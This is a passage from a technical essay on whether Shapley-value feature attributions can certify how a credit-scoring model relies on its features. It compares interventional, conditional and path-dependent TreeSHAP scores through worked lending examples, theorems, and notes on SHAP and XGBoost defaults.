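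The model is linear, so the interventional rule splits the shortfall in the ratio *a* to 1 − *a*. Under the conditional rule, either column alone determines the applicant's income and the output, so whichever column comes first gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders splits the shortfall equally.

| Model | Interventional, first column | Interventional, second column | Conditional, each column |
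|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0.9 | −18 | −2 | −10 |
| *a* = 0.1 | −2 | −18 | −10 |

The interventional ranking flips between two models that have made the same prediction for every person. Real data offer many chances for this, since one exact relationship among the features is enough to create a whole family of such models. Researchers have built models that exploit this. On US census data, Frye and colleagues compared two networks that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. The average interventional score for sex was zero in one of them, although the two had similar conditional scores.

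Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) use this contrast in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* to split implementation invariance into two properties. The weak property is the usual definition, which interventional scores satisfy. The strong property requires equal scores for models that agree on every realistic input, and only conditional scores satisfy it.

### The continuity theorem

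Exact agreement is a special case. Two models trained on the same problem usually agree approximately, and one would like their scores to agree approximately too. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, proved that conditional scores behave in this way. For any two models *f* and *g* with conditional Shapley values $\varphi^f$ and $\varphi^g$,

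$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \big(\varphi_i^f(X) - \varphi_i^g(X)\big)^2\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(X) - g(X))^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is the mean squared difference between the two models' outputs on real applicants, which anyone with both models and a sample of records can estimate. If the root-mean-square difference between the outputs is one point, the root-mean-square difference between the scores is at most one point.

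Because Shapley values are linear, we can prove this by bounding the scores of *h* = *f* − *g*. Suppose we reveal an applicant's features one at a time in a fixed order and track the expected value of *h* given the features revealed so far. Each change in that value averages zero given what has already been revealed, so the changes are uncorrelated and their mean squares add up to the variance of *h*(*X*), which is at most the mean square of *h*(*X*). A feature's Shapley value is the average of its changes over all orders, and averaging cannot increase the sum of mean squares.

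No such bound holds in general for interventional scores. Suppose a model has two features that record whether an applicant owns a home, one from the application form and one from the land registry. Half of applicants are owners, and the sources disagree for two applicants in a thousand, one in each direction. Someone adds a rule that gives 100 extra points when the form says "owner" and the registry says "not owner". This changes the output for one applicant in a thousand. But the interventional calculation pairs an owner's form entry with a randomly drawn registry entry, which is "not owner" half the time, so the rule moves the interventional scores of nearly every applicant by about 25 points, up for one feature and down for the other. The conditional scores for these applicants move by 0.15 points or less.

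If the two sources never disagreed, the rule would change no output on the data, but the interventional scores would still move by 25 points. Models that behave identically on the data can therefore have different interventional scores. Miroshnikov and colleagues show that, in this sense, interventional attribution can be undefined as a function of a model's behaviour on data.

It can also be defined but unbounded, meaning that a small change in outputs can produce an arbitrarily large change in scores. This happens when some combinations of two features' values occur much less often than they would if the features were independent, and the ratio of expected to actual frequency grows without limit and fast enough to outweigh the rarity of the values themselves. It does not happen when no combination is much rarer than independence would imply.

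The scores can even be much larger than the output they are supposed to explain. In an example adapted from Miroshnikov and colleagues, a model returns ten times the difference between two income columns that agree to within a few hundred. Both columns average 50 (in thousands). For an applicant with recorded incomes of 30.0 and 29.9, the output is 1, and the interventional scores are −200 and +201. These scores correctly sum to the output, but they don't help the applicant understand why it is 1.

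The theorem averages over applicants, which limits its use in an audit because an unusual applicant's scores could still change a lot. Lin and colleagues proved a bound for each applicant separately. With *d* features, the two lists of conditional scores can differ, in Euclidean distance, by at most 2√*d* times the largest difference between the models on any realistic input. The same bound holds for interventional scores, but with the largest difference taken over all inputs, realistic or not. Requiring the models to be close on every realistic input is still demanding, because those inputs include rare kinds of people on whom two otherwise similar models may disagree.

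Yeh and colleagues regard this as a serious weakness. The conditional value for someone with an unusual set of features depends entirely on how the model treats the few people like them. They compared two networks that made the same prediction for more than 99% of people in a census sample, and the estimated conditional score for sex in one network was less than half as large as in the other. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the absolute change and assumes exact scores, but it shows that in practice close agreement on most people does not guarantee similar scores.

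Continuity limits how much conditional scores can change, but it does not preserve their order. Suppose the two income columns are standardised and have a correlation of 0.99. For an applicant one standard deviation above average on both, the model with *a* = 0.9 gives conditional scores of 0.504 and 0.496, and the model with *a* = 0.1 gives 0.496 and 0.504. The ranking flips here too, although the gap between the scores is too small to be worth reporting. A conditional ranking is stable only when the gap between two scores is clearly larger than the possible change in either.

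Finally, the conditional rule gains stability across models but loses some stability across applicants. Lin and colleagues found that it has a weaker stability guarantee when the input changes slightly, because a small change in one known feature can greatly change the likely values of the others.

### Credit for features the model ignores

The main drawback of the conditional rule is that it can give credit to a feature the model never uses, even in a very simple model. Let *f*(*x*) = *x*₁, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0. The expected output is 1 given only *x*₁ = 1, and 0.9 given only *x*₂ = 1. The first feature therefore gets 0.55, the average of 1 and 0.1, and the second gets 0.45, the average of 0.9 and 0.

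For other inputs the result can be worse. With correlation ρ, the scores are *x*₁ − ρ*x*₂/2 and ρ*x*₂/2. When ρ is 0.9, an applicant at (0.5, 1) gets 0.05 for the feature that determines the output and 0.45 for the one the model ignores. The ignored feature gets the larger score whenever *x*₁ lies between 0 and ρ*x*₂. This happens for a share arcsin(ρ)/π of people, or 36% when ρ is 0.9. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, ran this test on 500 simulated inputs with a correlation of 0.85. Conditional scores ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of them, and the formula predicts 32%.

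In real data, almost every feature is correlated with another, so conditional attributions can give nonzero scores to features the model ignores. In *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019), Sundararajan and Najmi examined a linear model of diabetes that ignored seven of its ten features, and all seven got nonzero conditional scores. They warn that a fairness analyst could wrongly conclude that a model is sensitive to a feature it was required to ignore. Aas, Jullum and Løland, who were early advocates of conditional estimation, write in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) that a nonzero score for a feature with no influence on the prediction would be "very odd". The null-player property guarantees a zero score to a feature that has no effect on the value function, but not to every feature that has no effect on the model.

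A nonzero conditional score cannot certify that a model uses a feature. Better statistics make the problem worse because they detect the credit given to unused features more reliably. Gnasso simulated a model 2*x*₁ + *x*₃ whose unused feature *x*₂ had a correlation of 0.8 with *x*₁. The conditional importance was 1.28 for *x*₂ and 2.72 for *x*₁, and *x*₂ was significant in all 60 repetitions. With the interventional version, the true importance was 0 for *x*₂ and 4 for *x*₁, and *x*₂ was significant in 5% of repetitions, as expected for a test at that level.

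A conditional score of zero does not certify that a model ignores a feature either. Suppose two income columns always agree in the data and a model returns the difference between them. Its output is zero on every record in the data, and so are all its conditional scores. Yet the model uses both columns, and a typing error in one of them would change its output.

A nonzero conditional score proves that the feature carries information about the model's output. For at least one set of known features, also learning this feature's value changes the model's expected output.

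### The argument about proxies

Defenders of the conditional rule reply that this is what some audits need. A lender barred from using race can still use features that stand in for it. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (2020), also from researchers at Discover, notes that US lenders, who cannot use protected characteristics to build a model, may estimate them from surnames and addresses to check a finished model for bias. An auditor could add the estimated characteristic to the list of features and score it. If the model used postcode as a near-perfect substitute for race, the conditional score would be nonzero, while the interventional score would still be zero by construction.

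The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it supports a different claim from "the model uses race". Conditional scores also flag too many models. If race is correlated with income in the population, any model that uses income will give race a nonzero conditional score, whether or not anyone chose income for that reason. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) observes that a closely related importance score, based on predictive accuracy, is zero only for a feature independent of the outcome and of all other features. That is slightly too strong, since two features correlated only with each other would both score zero. Still, few features in a credit file come close to meeting the condition. An auditor who treats every nonzero score as evidence of a proxy would fail almost every lender. Auditors therefore have to consider the size of the score,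 but neither the theory nor the law supplies a threshold.

Defenders of the interventional rule reply that the difference between the models with *a* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.1 matters once the two income columns disagree. Suppose the supplier of the first column switches from yearly to monthly income without telling the lender. An applicant who earns 30,000 a year now has 2.5 in the first column and 30 in the second, both in thousands. The first model's output falls from 30 to 5.25, while the second's falls only to 27.25. Interventional scores computed the day before would have shown which model depended more on the first column, whereas conditional scores would have been identical for both. An applicant who finds an error in one column could likewise use interventional scores, but not conditional ones, to see how much a correction would help.

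Both sides are right about the models, but they disagree about which inputs an audit should cover. If the population is stable and the question is how the lender has treated its applicants, there seems little reason to count behaviour on impossible inputs. But if the auditor has to vouch for a system that will run for years on data from suppliers who make mistakes, that behaviour is part of what the auditor certifies. Gnasso, who works on the conditional version, says that the two rules estimate different quantities and that it is wrong to present the conditional one as the only defensible choice. In the same paper, Gnasso calls conditional importance a valid statement of how a model uses features internally, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's own simulation of an unused feature.

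### Compromises

Several researchers have tried to keep the interventional rule's focus on the model while ignoring absurd inputs. Taufiq and colleagues propose forming hybrids in the usual way and then discarding the unrealistic ones. Their value function is

$$v_Z(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, (x_S, X_{\bar S}) \in Z\big],$$

where *X* is a randomly drawn record, as in the interventional rule, and *Z* is a region that counts as realistic. One choice for *Z* is every input whose probability density exceeds a threshold. Another is the smallest region that contains, say, 99.9% of the data. In practice, the auditor trains a classifier to recognise members of *Z*, which is easier than estimating every conditional distribution.

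In the test with *f* = *x*₁ and a correlation of 0.85, these manifold-restricted scores ranked the unused feature, *x*₂, first for 4% of inputs, compared with none for interventional scores and more than 30% for conditional ones. Taufiq and colleagues then changed the model so that it also used *x*₂, but only outside the region that held 99.9% of the data. Interventional scores ranked *x*₂ first for more than half of the inputs in this second test, compared with about 10% for the restricted scores. The restricted scores are a reasonable compromise in both tests.

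But the result depends on the choice of *Z*. In the lending example, if all four combinations of income and debt count as realistic, nothing is discarded and the scores are the interventional ones, −24 for income and −14 for debt. Suppose the auditor instead requires a combination to appear at least twice in the ten records. Only two qualify: low income with high debt, which scores 10, and high income with low debt, which scores 90. The average is 50 when neither feature is known, and knowing either the refused applicant's income or their debt lowers it to 10. Income and debt now tie at −20 each because of the auditor's threshold, which cannot be derived from the model.

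The restricted rule also loses the guarantee that made interventional scores useful for proving that a model uses a feature. An ignored feature is certain to get zero only if its value has no effect on whether an input counts as realistic. When features are strongly correlated, its value always has some effect, because knowing one feature limits the plausible values of the other. If a two-valued feature has an exact copy, the only realistic hybrids are those in which the copies agree. The restricted scores then equal the conditional ones, so the rule offers no compromise in the case the two sides disagree about.

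Yeh and colleagues keep all the hybrids but multiply the model's output on each by the hybrid's probability density, so that unlikely hybrids have little weight. They prove that only this value function satisfies a list of conditions, including that changes to the model in sparse regions should have a limited effect. But the resulting scores explain the product of output and density, which the lender doesn't use to decide. Taufiq and colleagues give a counterexample in which *x*₁ and *x*₂ are independent standard normal features and the model is exp(*x*₁²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels *x*₁ and leaves a function of *x*₂ alone, so *x*₁ scores zero even though it is the only feature the model uses, and *x*₂ receives all the attribution.

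Another proposal uses knowledge of how the features cause one another. If a raise leads people to pay down debt, one could credit income for both its direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through debt. According to *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024), such methods capture these indirect effects but give up the symmetry between features that Shapley's formula assumes. They also require a causal theory of borrowing, and part of the appeal of the interventional rule was that it didn't need one.

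Miroshnikov and colleagues instead put strongly dependent features into groups and treat each group as a single feature in the Shapley formula. If the groups are independent of one another, each group's interventional and conditional scores are equal, because the known groups carry no information about the unknown ones. The two income columns would form one group with a score of −20 under either rule and for any value of *a*. The continuity theorem then covers the interventional scores as well. Gnasso also recommends grouping features with correlations around 0.9 or higher, where the confidence intervals fail. However, a group score does not show which member of the group the model uses. If an auditor groups race with postcode because the two are strongly dependent, the group's score will be the same whether the model uses race, postcode or both.

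## Path-dependent TreeSHAP and identical trees that it ranks differently

Interventional scores require background data, and conditional scores require an estimate of how the features depend on one another. An auditor may have neither, for example if a vendor hands over a model file but refuses, on privacy grounds, to release its customers' records. If the model consists of decision trees, path-dependent TreeSHAP can still score its features using only the trees and the training counts stored in them. The auditor also doesn't have to choose a comparison group.

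Path-dependent TreeSHAP is very fast. Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, timed several algorithms on 8,000 predictions of a small XGBoost model with 20 trees. Path-dependent TreeSHAP took about a tenth of a second, while interventional TreeSHAP with 8,000 background rows took nearly five minutes. But newer exact algorithms for interventional scores took only 1.3 seconds, so speed is now a weaker reason to use the path-dependent method.

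Lundberg, Lee and the algorithm's other designers had some reason to expect its scores to approximate conditional ones. If a tree tests income and then debt, the counts below the low-income branch describe the debts of low-income applicants only, as the conditional rule requires.

### How the algorithm works

Suppose the top node of a tree *T* tests feature *j*, and *n* training records reached that node, of which $n_L$ went left and $n_R$ went right. Write $T_L$ and $T_R$ for the two subtrees, and $T_x$ for the one that the applicant *x* would enter. The value function is then

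$$v(S;T)=\begin{cases} v(S;T_x) & \text{if } j\in S,\\[4pt] \dfrac{n_L}{n}\,v(S;T_L)+\dfrac{n_R}{n}\,v(S;T_R) & \text{if } j\notin S.\end{cases}$$

This is the branch-averaging rule from the first section, written in symbols. It applies recursively down to the leaves, where the value is the leaf's output. For an ensemble, the value is the sum of the trees' values.

Working down the tree this way gives every leaf a weight. If no features are known, a leaf's weight is the product of the shares along the path to it, which equals the fraction of training records in that leaf. If a feature is known and the applicant meets the leaf's conditions on it, that feature's shares drop out of the product. If the applicant fails any of those conditions, the weight is zero.

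Because the weights are products, the algorithm can avoid the sum over all sets of features. Let *R* be the leaf's output times its weight when nothing is known, and let $q_i$ be the factor by which knowing feature *i* multiplies the weight. In the form that *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* uses, the leaf contributes

$$R\,(q_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{j\neq i}\big(1-p+p\,q_j\big)\,dp$$

to the score of feature *i*, where the product runs over the other features tested on the way to the leaf. To see why, imagine that each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature *i* arrives at time *p*, every other feature has already arrived with probability *p*, so on average it multiplies the weight by $1-p+p\,q_j$. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* evaluates the integrand at eight fixed values of *p*, which in practice gives all the accuracy that single-precision numbers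 can hold.

Take the lending tree that tests income first, and the refused applicant with low income and high debt. The applicant's own leaf has an output of 10 and holds four of the ten records, so *R* is 4. Half of the records had low income, so knowing income doubles the weight. Four of the five low-income records had high debt, so knowing debt multiplies it by 1.25. The leaf therefore gives income 4 × 1 × 1.125 = 4.5 and debt 4 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 1.5. The other leaves work in the same way:

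| Leaf | Output | *R* | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income, high debt | 10 | 4 | +4.5 | +1.5 |
| Low income, low debt | 30 | 3 | +1.5 | −4.5 |
| High income, high debt | 50 | 5 | −15 | +10 |
| High income, low debt | 90 | 36 | −18 | −18 |
| Total | | 48 | −27 | −11 |

### The lending tree with its tests swapped

The same lending model can also be written as a tree that tests debt first and income second. Every applicant gets the same output as before, but the counts change because the lower nodes now split the high-debt and low-debt applicants by income.

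High debt alone now leads down the high-debt branch, where four of the five records had low income, so the value of high debt alone is 18. Low income alone doesn't determine the result of the debt test at the top, so the algorithm weights the two branches equally, because each has five records, and gets 20.

| Tree | Low income alone | High debt alone | Score for income | Score for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
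| Income tested first | 14 | 30 | −27 | −11 |
| Debt tested first | 20 | 18 | −18 | −20 |

A lender who used these scores to pick the main reason for the refusal would name income with one tree and debt with the other.

The rankings differ because knowing a feature affects only the weights below the node that tests it. When the tree tests debt first, knowing that debt is high changes the weights at the income test below. Knowing that income is low should also make high debt more likely, but the debt test is above the income test, so its weights stay at five to five. The feature tested first therefore gets its conditional value, and the other gets its interventional value. In larger trees the mixture is harder to describe. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem and traces it to an implicit assumption that the features a tree splits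 on are independent of the remaining ones.

If the features are independent, the problem disappears. The share stored at a node estimates the chance that a record passes the node's test, given that it passed all the tests above. Under independence, earlier tests on other features don't affect that chance. The product of the shares for the unknown features is then the probability that those features meet the leaf's conditions, which is the weight that the interventional rule gives the leaf. This probability doesn't depend on the order of the tests.

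For example, suppose the four combinations of income and debt were equally common in the lender's records. Then, in both trees and under all three value functions, low income alone would be worth 20 and high debt alone 30, so income would score −22.5 and debt −12.5. In a real sample, even independent features are slightly correlated by chance, so small differences would remain. These differences shrink as the training data grow.

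### Two trees that are almost equally likely

A defender of the method could reply that training would produce only one of the two lending trees. Training software grows a tree from the top and at each node picks the test that best separates the outcomes. If the past applicants' outcomes matched the model's outputs, the software would clearly pick income first.

Filom and colleagues anticipated this reply in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*. They constructed a case in which the two possible first tests are almost equally good. It has two features, *X*₁ and *X*₂, which divide the data into four quadrants:

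| | Left (*X*₁ below 0) | Right (*X*₁ above 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Upper (*X*₂ above 0) | 27% of the data, output 1 | 39% of the data, output 2 |
| Lower (*X*₂ below 0) | 33% of the data, output 2.03 | 1% of the data, output 2.03 |

The average output is 1.740, so an input in the upper left, which gets 1, is 0.740 below average.

The first tree tests *X*₂ at the top. Its lower branch is a single leaf, and its upper branch goes on to test *X*₁. Knowing only that *X*₁ is on the left, the algorithm averages the two branches and gets 0.34 × 2.03 + 0.66 × 1 = 1.350. Knowing only that *X*₂ is in the upper half, it gets (0.27 × 1 + 0.39 × 2) / 0.66 = 1.591. The scores are

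$$\varphi_1=\tfrac12\big[(1.350-1.740)+(1-1.591)\big]=-0.490,\qquad \varphi_2=\tfrac12\big[(1.591-1.740)+(1-1.350)\big]=-0.250.$$

The second tree tests *X*₁ at the top and then *X*₂ on both sides. The value for the left half alone is now (0.33 × 2.03 + 0.27 × 1) / 0.60 = 1.567, and for the upper half alone it is 0.60 × 1 + 0.40 × 2 = 1.4. The same formula gives −0.287 for *X*₁ and −0.453 for *X*₂.

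| Scores at an upper-left input | *X*₁ | *X*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, *X*₂ tested first | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Path-dependent, *X*₁ tested first | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Interventional, either tree | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional, either tree | −0.382 | −0.358 |

(The conditional row assumes that a feature's exact position within its half tells us nothing more about the other feature.)

By the size of the attributions, *X*₁ ranks higher in the first tree and *X*₂ ranks higher in the second. Filom and colleagues rank by signed value, which gives the opposite order in each tree, but they also find that the order flips between the trees. The flip occurs for every input in the upper-left quadrant, which holds 27% of the data. In the other three quadrants, the order is the same for both trees.

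The two standard rules, interventional and conditional, both put *X*₁ slightly ahead. Path-dependent scores make that lead five to ten times larger on the first tree and put *X*₁ clearly behind on the second, so they don't fall between the two standard scores either.

Filom and colleagues conclude that training is almost equally likely to produce either tree, but this depends on the amount of data. For a numerical output, training usually picks the test that leaves the least variance within the branches. Here the variance starts at 0.203 and falls to 0.160 if the tree tests *X*₂ first, or 0.158 if it tests *X*₁ first. If the software chose only between these two tests, it would choose the slightly worse one in about 35% of random samples of 1,000 records and almost never in samples of 100,000. However, raising the output of the lower half from 2.03 to about 2.0365 barely changes the scores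 and makes the two tests equally good, so chance decides between them at any sample size.

An audit's claims about reliance, as defined at the start, concern how outputs change when inputs change. The two trees give the same output for every input, so a ranking that differs between them must be wrong about at least one. One could also object that they are different models because they compute their outputs in a different order. A programmer might care about that difference, but it doesn't affect any applicant.

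### Opposite signs

The arrangement of a tree can determine whether a feature seems to raise or lower the output. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model returns 10 if two features are both low or both high, and −5 if they differ. Both features are low in 20% of the records and both are high in 60%, while each of the two mixed groups makes up 10%, so the average output is 7.

For an input low on both features, the output is 10. If the tree tests feature 1 first, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives feature 1 a score of 4.25 and feature 2 a score of −1.25. If the tree tests feature 2 first, the scores swap. The two features play identical roles in the model and in the data, so any reasonable method should give them equal scores. Interventional attribution gives each of them 1.5.

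Liu and colleagues use this example to prove that path-dependent scores need not converge to the interventional ones, however large the training set. When the tree tests the first feature first, the path-dependent value of knowing only that this feature is low is 5, because two thirds of the records with that value are also low on the second feature. The interventional value is −0.5, because only 30% of all records are low on the second feature. Both proportions are properties of the population, so more data would not remove the difference.

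### Unused features with a score, and used features without one

The three examples so far concern rankings. Exclusion and use claims fail as well, and a simple tree is enough to show it.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants live in the north of a city and half in the south. 90% of northern applicants have low savings, compared with 10% of southern ones. The model returns 1 for high savings and 0 for low savings, regardless of district. A tree with a single split on savings can compute this, and path-dependent TreeSHAP gives district a score of zero for that tree.

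But a tree with the same outputs could test district first and then savings in both branches. A random forest could easily grow this tree, because it considers only a random subset of the features at each node, and the subset at the top might not include savings.

An applicant from the north with high savings gets an output of 1, against an average of 0.5. Given only the district, the expected output is 0.1, the average in the north. Given only the high savings, it is 1, since both branches lead to that output. District therefore scores ½[(0.1 − 0.5) + (1 − 1)] = −0.2, and savings scores ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.1)] = 0.7. An auditor would conclude that living in the north counted against this applicant, although the district had no effect on the decision.

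These happen to be the conditional scores, whereas the tree with a single test gets the interventional scores, 0 and 0.5. So the same function can get either set of scores, depending on whether its tree has a redundant test at the top.

A nonzero path-dependent score therefore can't certify a use claim. It proves only that some tree in the ensemble tests the feature, which anyone with the model file could establish by listing the tests. An auditor who requires a zero score before accepting an exclusion claim would reject this model, even though it satisfies the claim.

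A zero score for every applicant doesn't certify that the model ignores a feature either. A modified model adds 0.2 for applicants from the north and subtracts 0.2 for those from the south, with the district test still at the top. Its outputs are 0.2 and 1.2 in the north, and −0.2 and 0.8 in the south. Changing an applicant's district from north to south always lowers the output by 0.4.

The average output is still 0.5. For the applicant from the north with high savings, district alone is now worth 0.3 and high savings alone is worth 1, so district scores

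$$\tfrac12\big[(0.3-0.5)+(1.2-1)\big]=0.$$

The other three kinds of applicant also get exactly zero for district. The advantage the model gives the north cancels the penalty that district receives because it correlates with savings. An auditor could examine every applicant's score without finding any sign that the model uses district. The interventional scores for district are +0.2 in the north and −0.2 in the south. Exact cancellation requires coincidence or deliberate design, but approximate cancellation is enough to bring a score below an auditor's threshold.

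### Whether the errors average out

Real models usually add up many trees, so these errors might cancel. Liu and colleagues tested this in simulations using two features with a correlation of only 0.3. The outcome variable was the sum of the features plus twice their product, plus noise. They trained XGBoost models on 500 or 5,000 records, repeated each experiment 100 times, and compared the path-dependent scores with the interventional scores under the true distribution.

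More data did not shrink the error of the path-dependent scores, but it substantially shrank the error of FastPD, the paper's own exact method for interventional scores. In a version with eight features and correlations of 0.7, path-dependent TreeSHAP did noticeably worse. With uncorrelated features it came close to the right answer but was still less accurate than FastPD, because each stored share uses only the records that reached that node.

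They also trained XGBoost models on 96 public datasets. They split each model's predictions into components due to single features and combinations of features, and measured the average size of the largest components. The path-dependent weights, which come from counts over the entire training set, gave sizes that differed by more than 30% from FastPD's full-data results on 33 datasets. FastPD with only 50 random background rows differed this much on 18 datasets, and with 100 rows on 9. Shapley values are weighted sums of these components, so errors in the components carry over to them, though some may cancel.

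The differences can change how people interpret a model. In a model that predicted high incomes from US census data, FastPD attributed a slight increase in the prediction to being a husband of prime working age, beyond the separate effects of age and family role. With the path-dependent weights, this effect was zero.

All these comparisons treat the interventional scores as correct. Someone who wants conditional scores could reject that standard, but Filom and colleagues show that path-dependent scores do not in general converge to the conditional scores either.

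### Other methods that depend on the tree

Several related methods have the same inconsistency. The weights come from a procedure that Jerome Friedman published in 2001 for plotting a feature's average effect, and Liu and colleagues show that this procedure is inconsistent in the same way.

Saabas's older, simpler method for explaining a tree follows the applicant from the top to a leaf and credits each tested feature with the change in the average output at that step. In the lending tree that tests income first, the average goes from 48 to 14 to 10, so income gets −34 and debt gets −4. In the tree that tests debt first, it goes from 48 to 18 to 10, so debt gets −30 and income gets −8. In effect, the method uses only one of the possible orders of the features, the order in which the tree tests them.

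Campbell and colleagues proposed a different change in 2022, the "eject" variant. When the algorithm reaches a test of an unknown feature, it stops and returns the average output at that node. This variant can reverse the ranking even when the features are independent. Filom and colleagues give an example with four equally common quadrants. Suppose the output is 4 in the upper left and 0 everywhere else. For an upper-left input, a tree that tests *X*₁ first gives *X*₁ a score of 2 and *X*₂ a score of 1, and a tree that tests *X*₂ first gives the reverse. The two first tests are equally good, so training does not favor either tree. Path-dependent TreeSHAP would give both features 1.5 in both trees.

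### Which variant the software uses

*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* calls the path-dependent variant the most widely used, but acknowledges that it can explain equivalent trees differently. The variant's wide use is probably due in part to software defaults.

The tree explainer in the SHAP package has an option that selects the variant. According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which gives interventional scores if the user supplies background data and path-dependent scores otherwise. The claim in the GitHub thread mentioned earlier that SHAP is interventional by default is therefore true of this explainer only when the user supplies background data.

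The shortest way to call the explainer is to pass it only the model, as SHAP's example notebook *League of Legends Win Prediction with XGBoost* does. The package then prints a one-line message that it has switched to the path-dependent setting because it received no background data. Someone who copies the example and overlooks this message will get path-dependent scores without having chosen them.

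Two other settings matter to an auditor. The package can explain a classifier's output as a probability only in interventional mode. Path-dependent scores for an XGBoost classifier explain its log odds. The option for quick approximate scores runs Saabas's method, which the documentation warns puts too much weight on a tree's lower splits.

XGBoost's built-in function for computing scores is path-dependent. In 2026, code from *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* replaced the function's original algorithm. XGBoost's announcement of version 3.3.0 (2026) cites the paper, and its *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)* (2026) lists further work on the GPU version. On twelve test models, the new code was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as the old on CPUs. It also fixes rounding errors that made the old algorithm unstable in trees more than 32 levels deep. But it computes the same path-dependent values, so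 it reverses rankings between identical trees just as the old code did.

If the user supplies no background data for an XGBoost model, SHAP calls XGBoost's own function and returns the result, so choosing one over the other makes no difference. According to Liu and colleagues, LightGBM also uses the path-dependent variant. This variant is also the default in the tree explainer of shapiq, a newer library for Shapley values and interactions.

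An auditor who receives a table labelled "SHAP values" for a tree model therefore needs to know whether it was computed with background data. Supplying this data takes one extra argument in SHAP. Liu and colleagues report that the package used at most 100 of the supplied rows, which may be too few to rank features whose values are close.

If the vendor won't release any records, the stored counts are still enough to compute interventional scores for symmetric trees, such as both lending trees, but not for the tree of Filom and colleagues that tests *X*₂ first. The interventional value of *X*₂ in that tree depends on how the inputs in its lower branch divide between left and right, which the file doesn't record because that branch ends in a single leaf.

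## The case that no attribution score can certify reliance

When a model has only one feature, the choice of value function doesn't affect the score, because there are no other features to fill in. Completeness alone fixes the score at the prediction minus the average prediction. For example, if the model is *f*(*x*) = *x*², with *x* uniform between −1 and 1, the average output is 1/3. At *x* = 0.577 the output is also 1/3, so the score is zero even though the output is rising there with a slope of 1.155.

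The sign of the score also does not reliably predict the direction of change. At *x* = 0.3 the score is −0.243, although increasing *x* would raise the output. Over all inputs, the score and the slope have the same sign exactly half the time, so an auditor who used the score to predict the direction would do no better than chance. Exact computation and better background data would not help, because these scores are already exact.

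Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the problem is general. They also cite a published exclusion claim based on small scores. In a 2021 study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

### The auditor as a hypothesis tester

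The theorem treats the auditor as running a statistical test of how the output responds when one feature moves by up to δ from an applicant's value. The null hypothesis might be that the output stays constant, and the alternative that it rises. The auditor sees only the scores, Φ(*f*), and applies a rule *h* that turns them into a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis.

Two numbers describe the quality of the rule. Specificity is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both refer to the worst case:

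$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\big[1-h(\Phi(f))\big],\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(\Phi(f))$$

Here $\mathcal F_0$ and $\mathcal F_1$ are the sets of models that satisfy the null hypothesis and the alternative, and "inf" means the lowest value over the set. An auditor who ignores the scores and rejects at random 30% of the time has a specificity of 70% and a sensitivity of 30%. Any such guesser's two numbers add up to one. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, for every attribution method that is complete and linear,

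$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1.$$

Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function. Interventional scores meet this condition, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks that adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline input to the applicant's input. Sarpong and Commey also list exact Shapley values, TreeSHAP, and KernelSHAP in the limit of unlimited samples as linear, but they mean that a feature's score in a sum of models is the sum of its scores in the individual models. Conditional scores have that property but fail the theorem's condition when features are correlated. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem for conditional scores but did not prove one.

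The theorem assumes that the feature can take values outside the neighbourhood of interest and that some of the background data lie there. It also assumes that the class of possible models is flexible enough to combine the relevant local behaviours with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size are usually flexible enough, but linear models are not. Tree ensembles produce steps instead of sloping lines, so the theorem as stated does not cover them, but its proof also works with steps.

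### Any local behaviour with any score

The proof constructs a model with the required properties. Suppose the applicant's value is 0.5, the background is again uniform between −1 and 1, and the auditor cares about inputs between 0.4 and 0.6. In this interval, the model's output rises with a slope of 1 and equals 0 at 0.5. To the right of 0.6, the output stays constant. To the left of 0.4, it continues as a straight line whose slope is left open for now.

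By completeness, the score is 0 minus the average output. Tilting the line on the left moves that average to any value we like, without touching the output between 0.4 and 0.6. The same trick works for a model that is flat or falling in the interval:

| Behaviour between 0.4 and 0.6 | Slope on the left that gives a score of 0 | Slope on the left that gives a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rising, slope 1 | −0.10 | 1.94 |
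| Flat | 0 | 2.04 |
| Falling, slope −1 | 0.10 | 2.14 |

An auditor who sees a score of 1 or a score of 0 cannot tell which of the three models produced it. If there are other features and the model ignores them, linearity keeps the score the same. Any rule based on the score must treat models with equal scores the same way, so making it more accurate on the rising model makes it less accurate on the falling one by the same amount.

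This is consistent with the earlier proof that a nonzero interventional score shows that the model uses the feature. The flat model with a score of 1 depends on the feature to the left of 0.4. The theorem concerns change near one applicant, which is a narrower question than whether the model depends on the feature anywhere.

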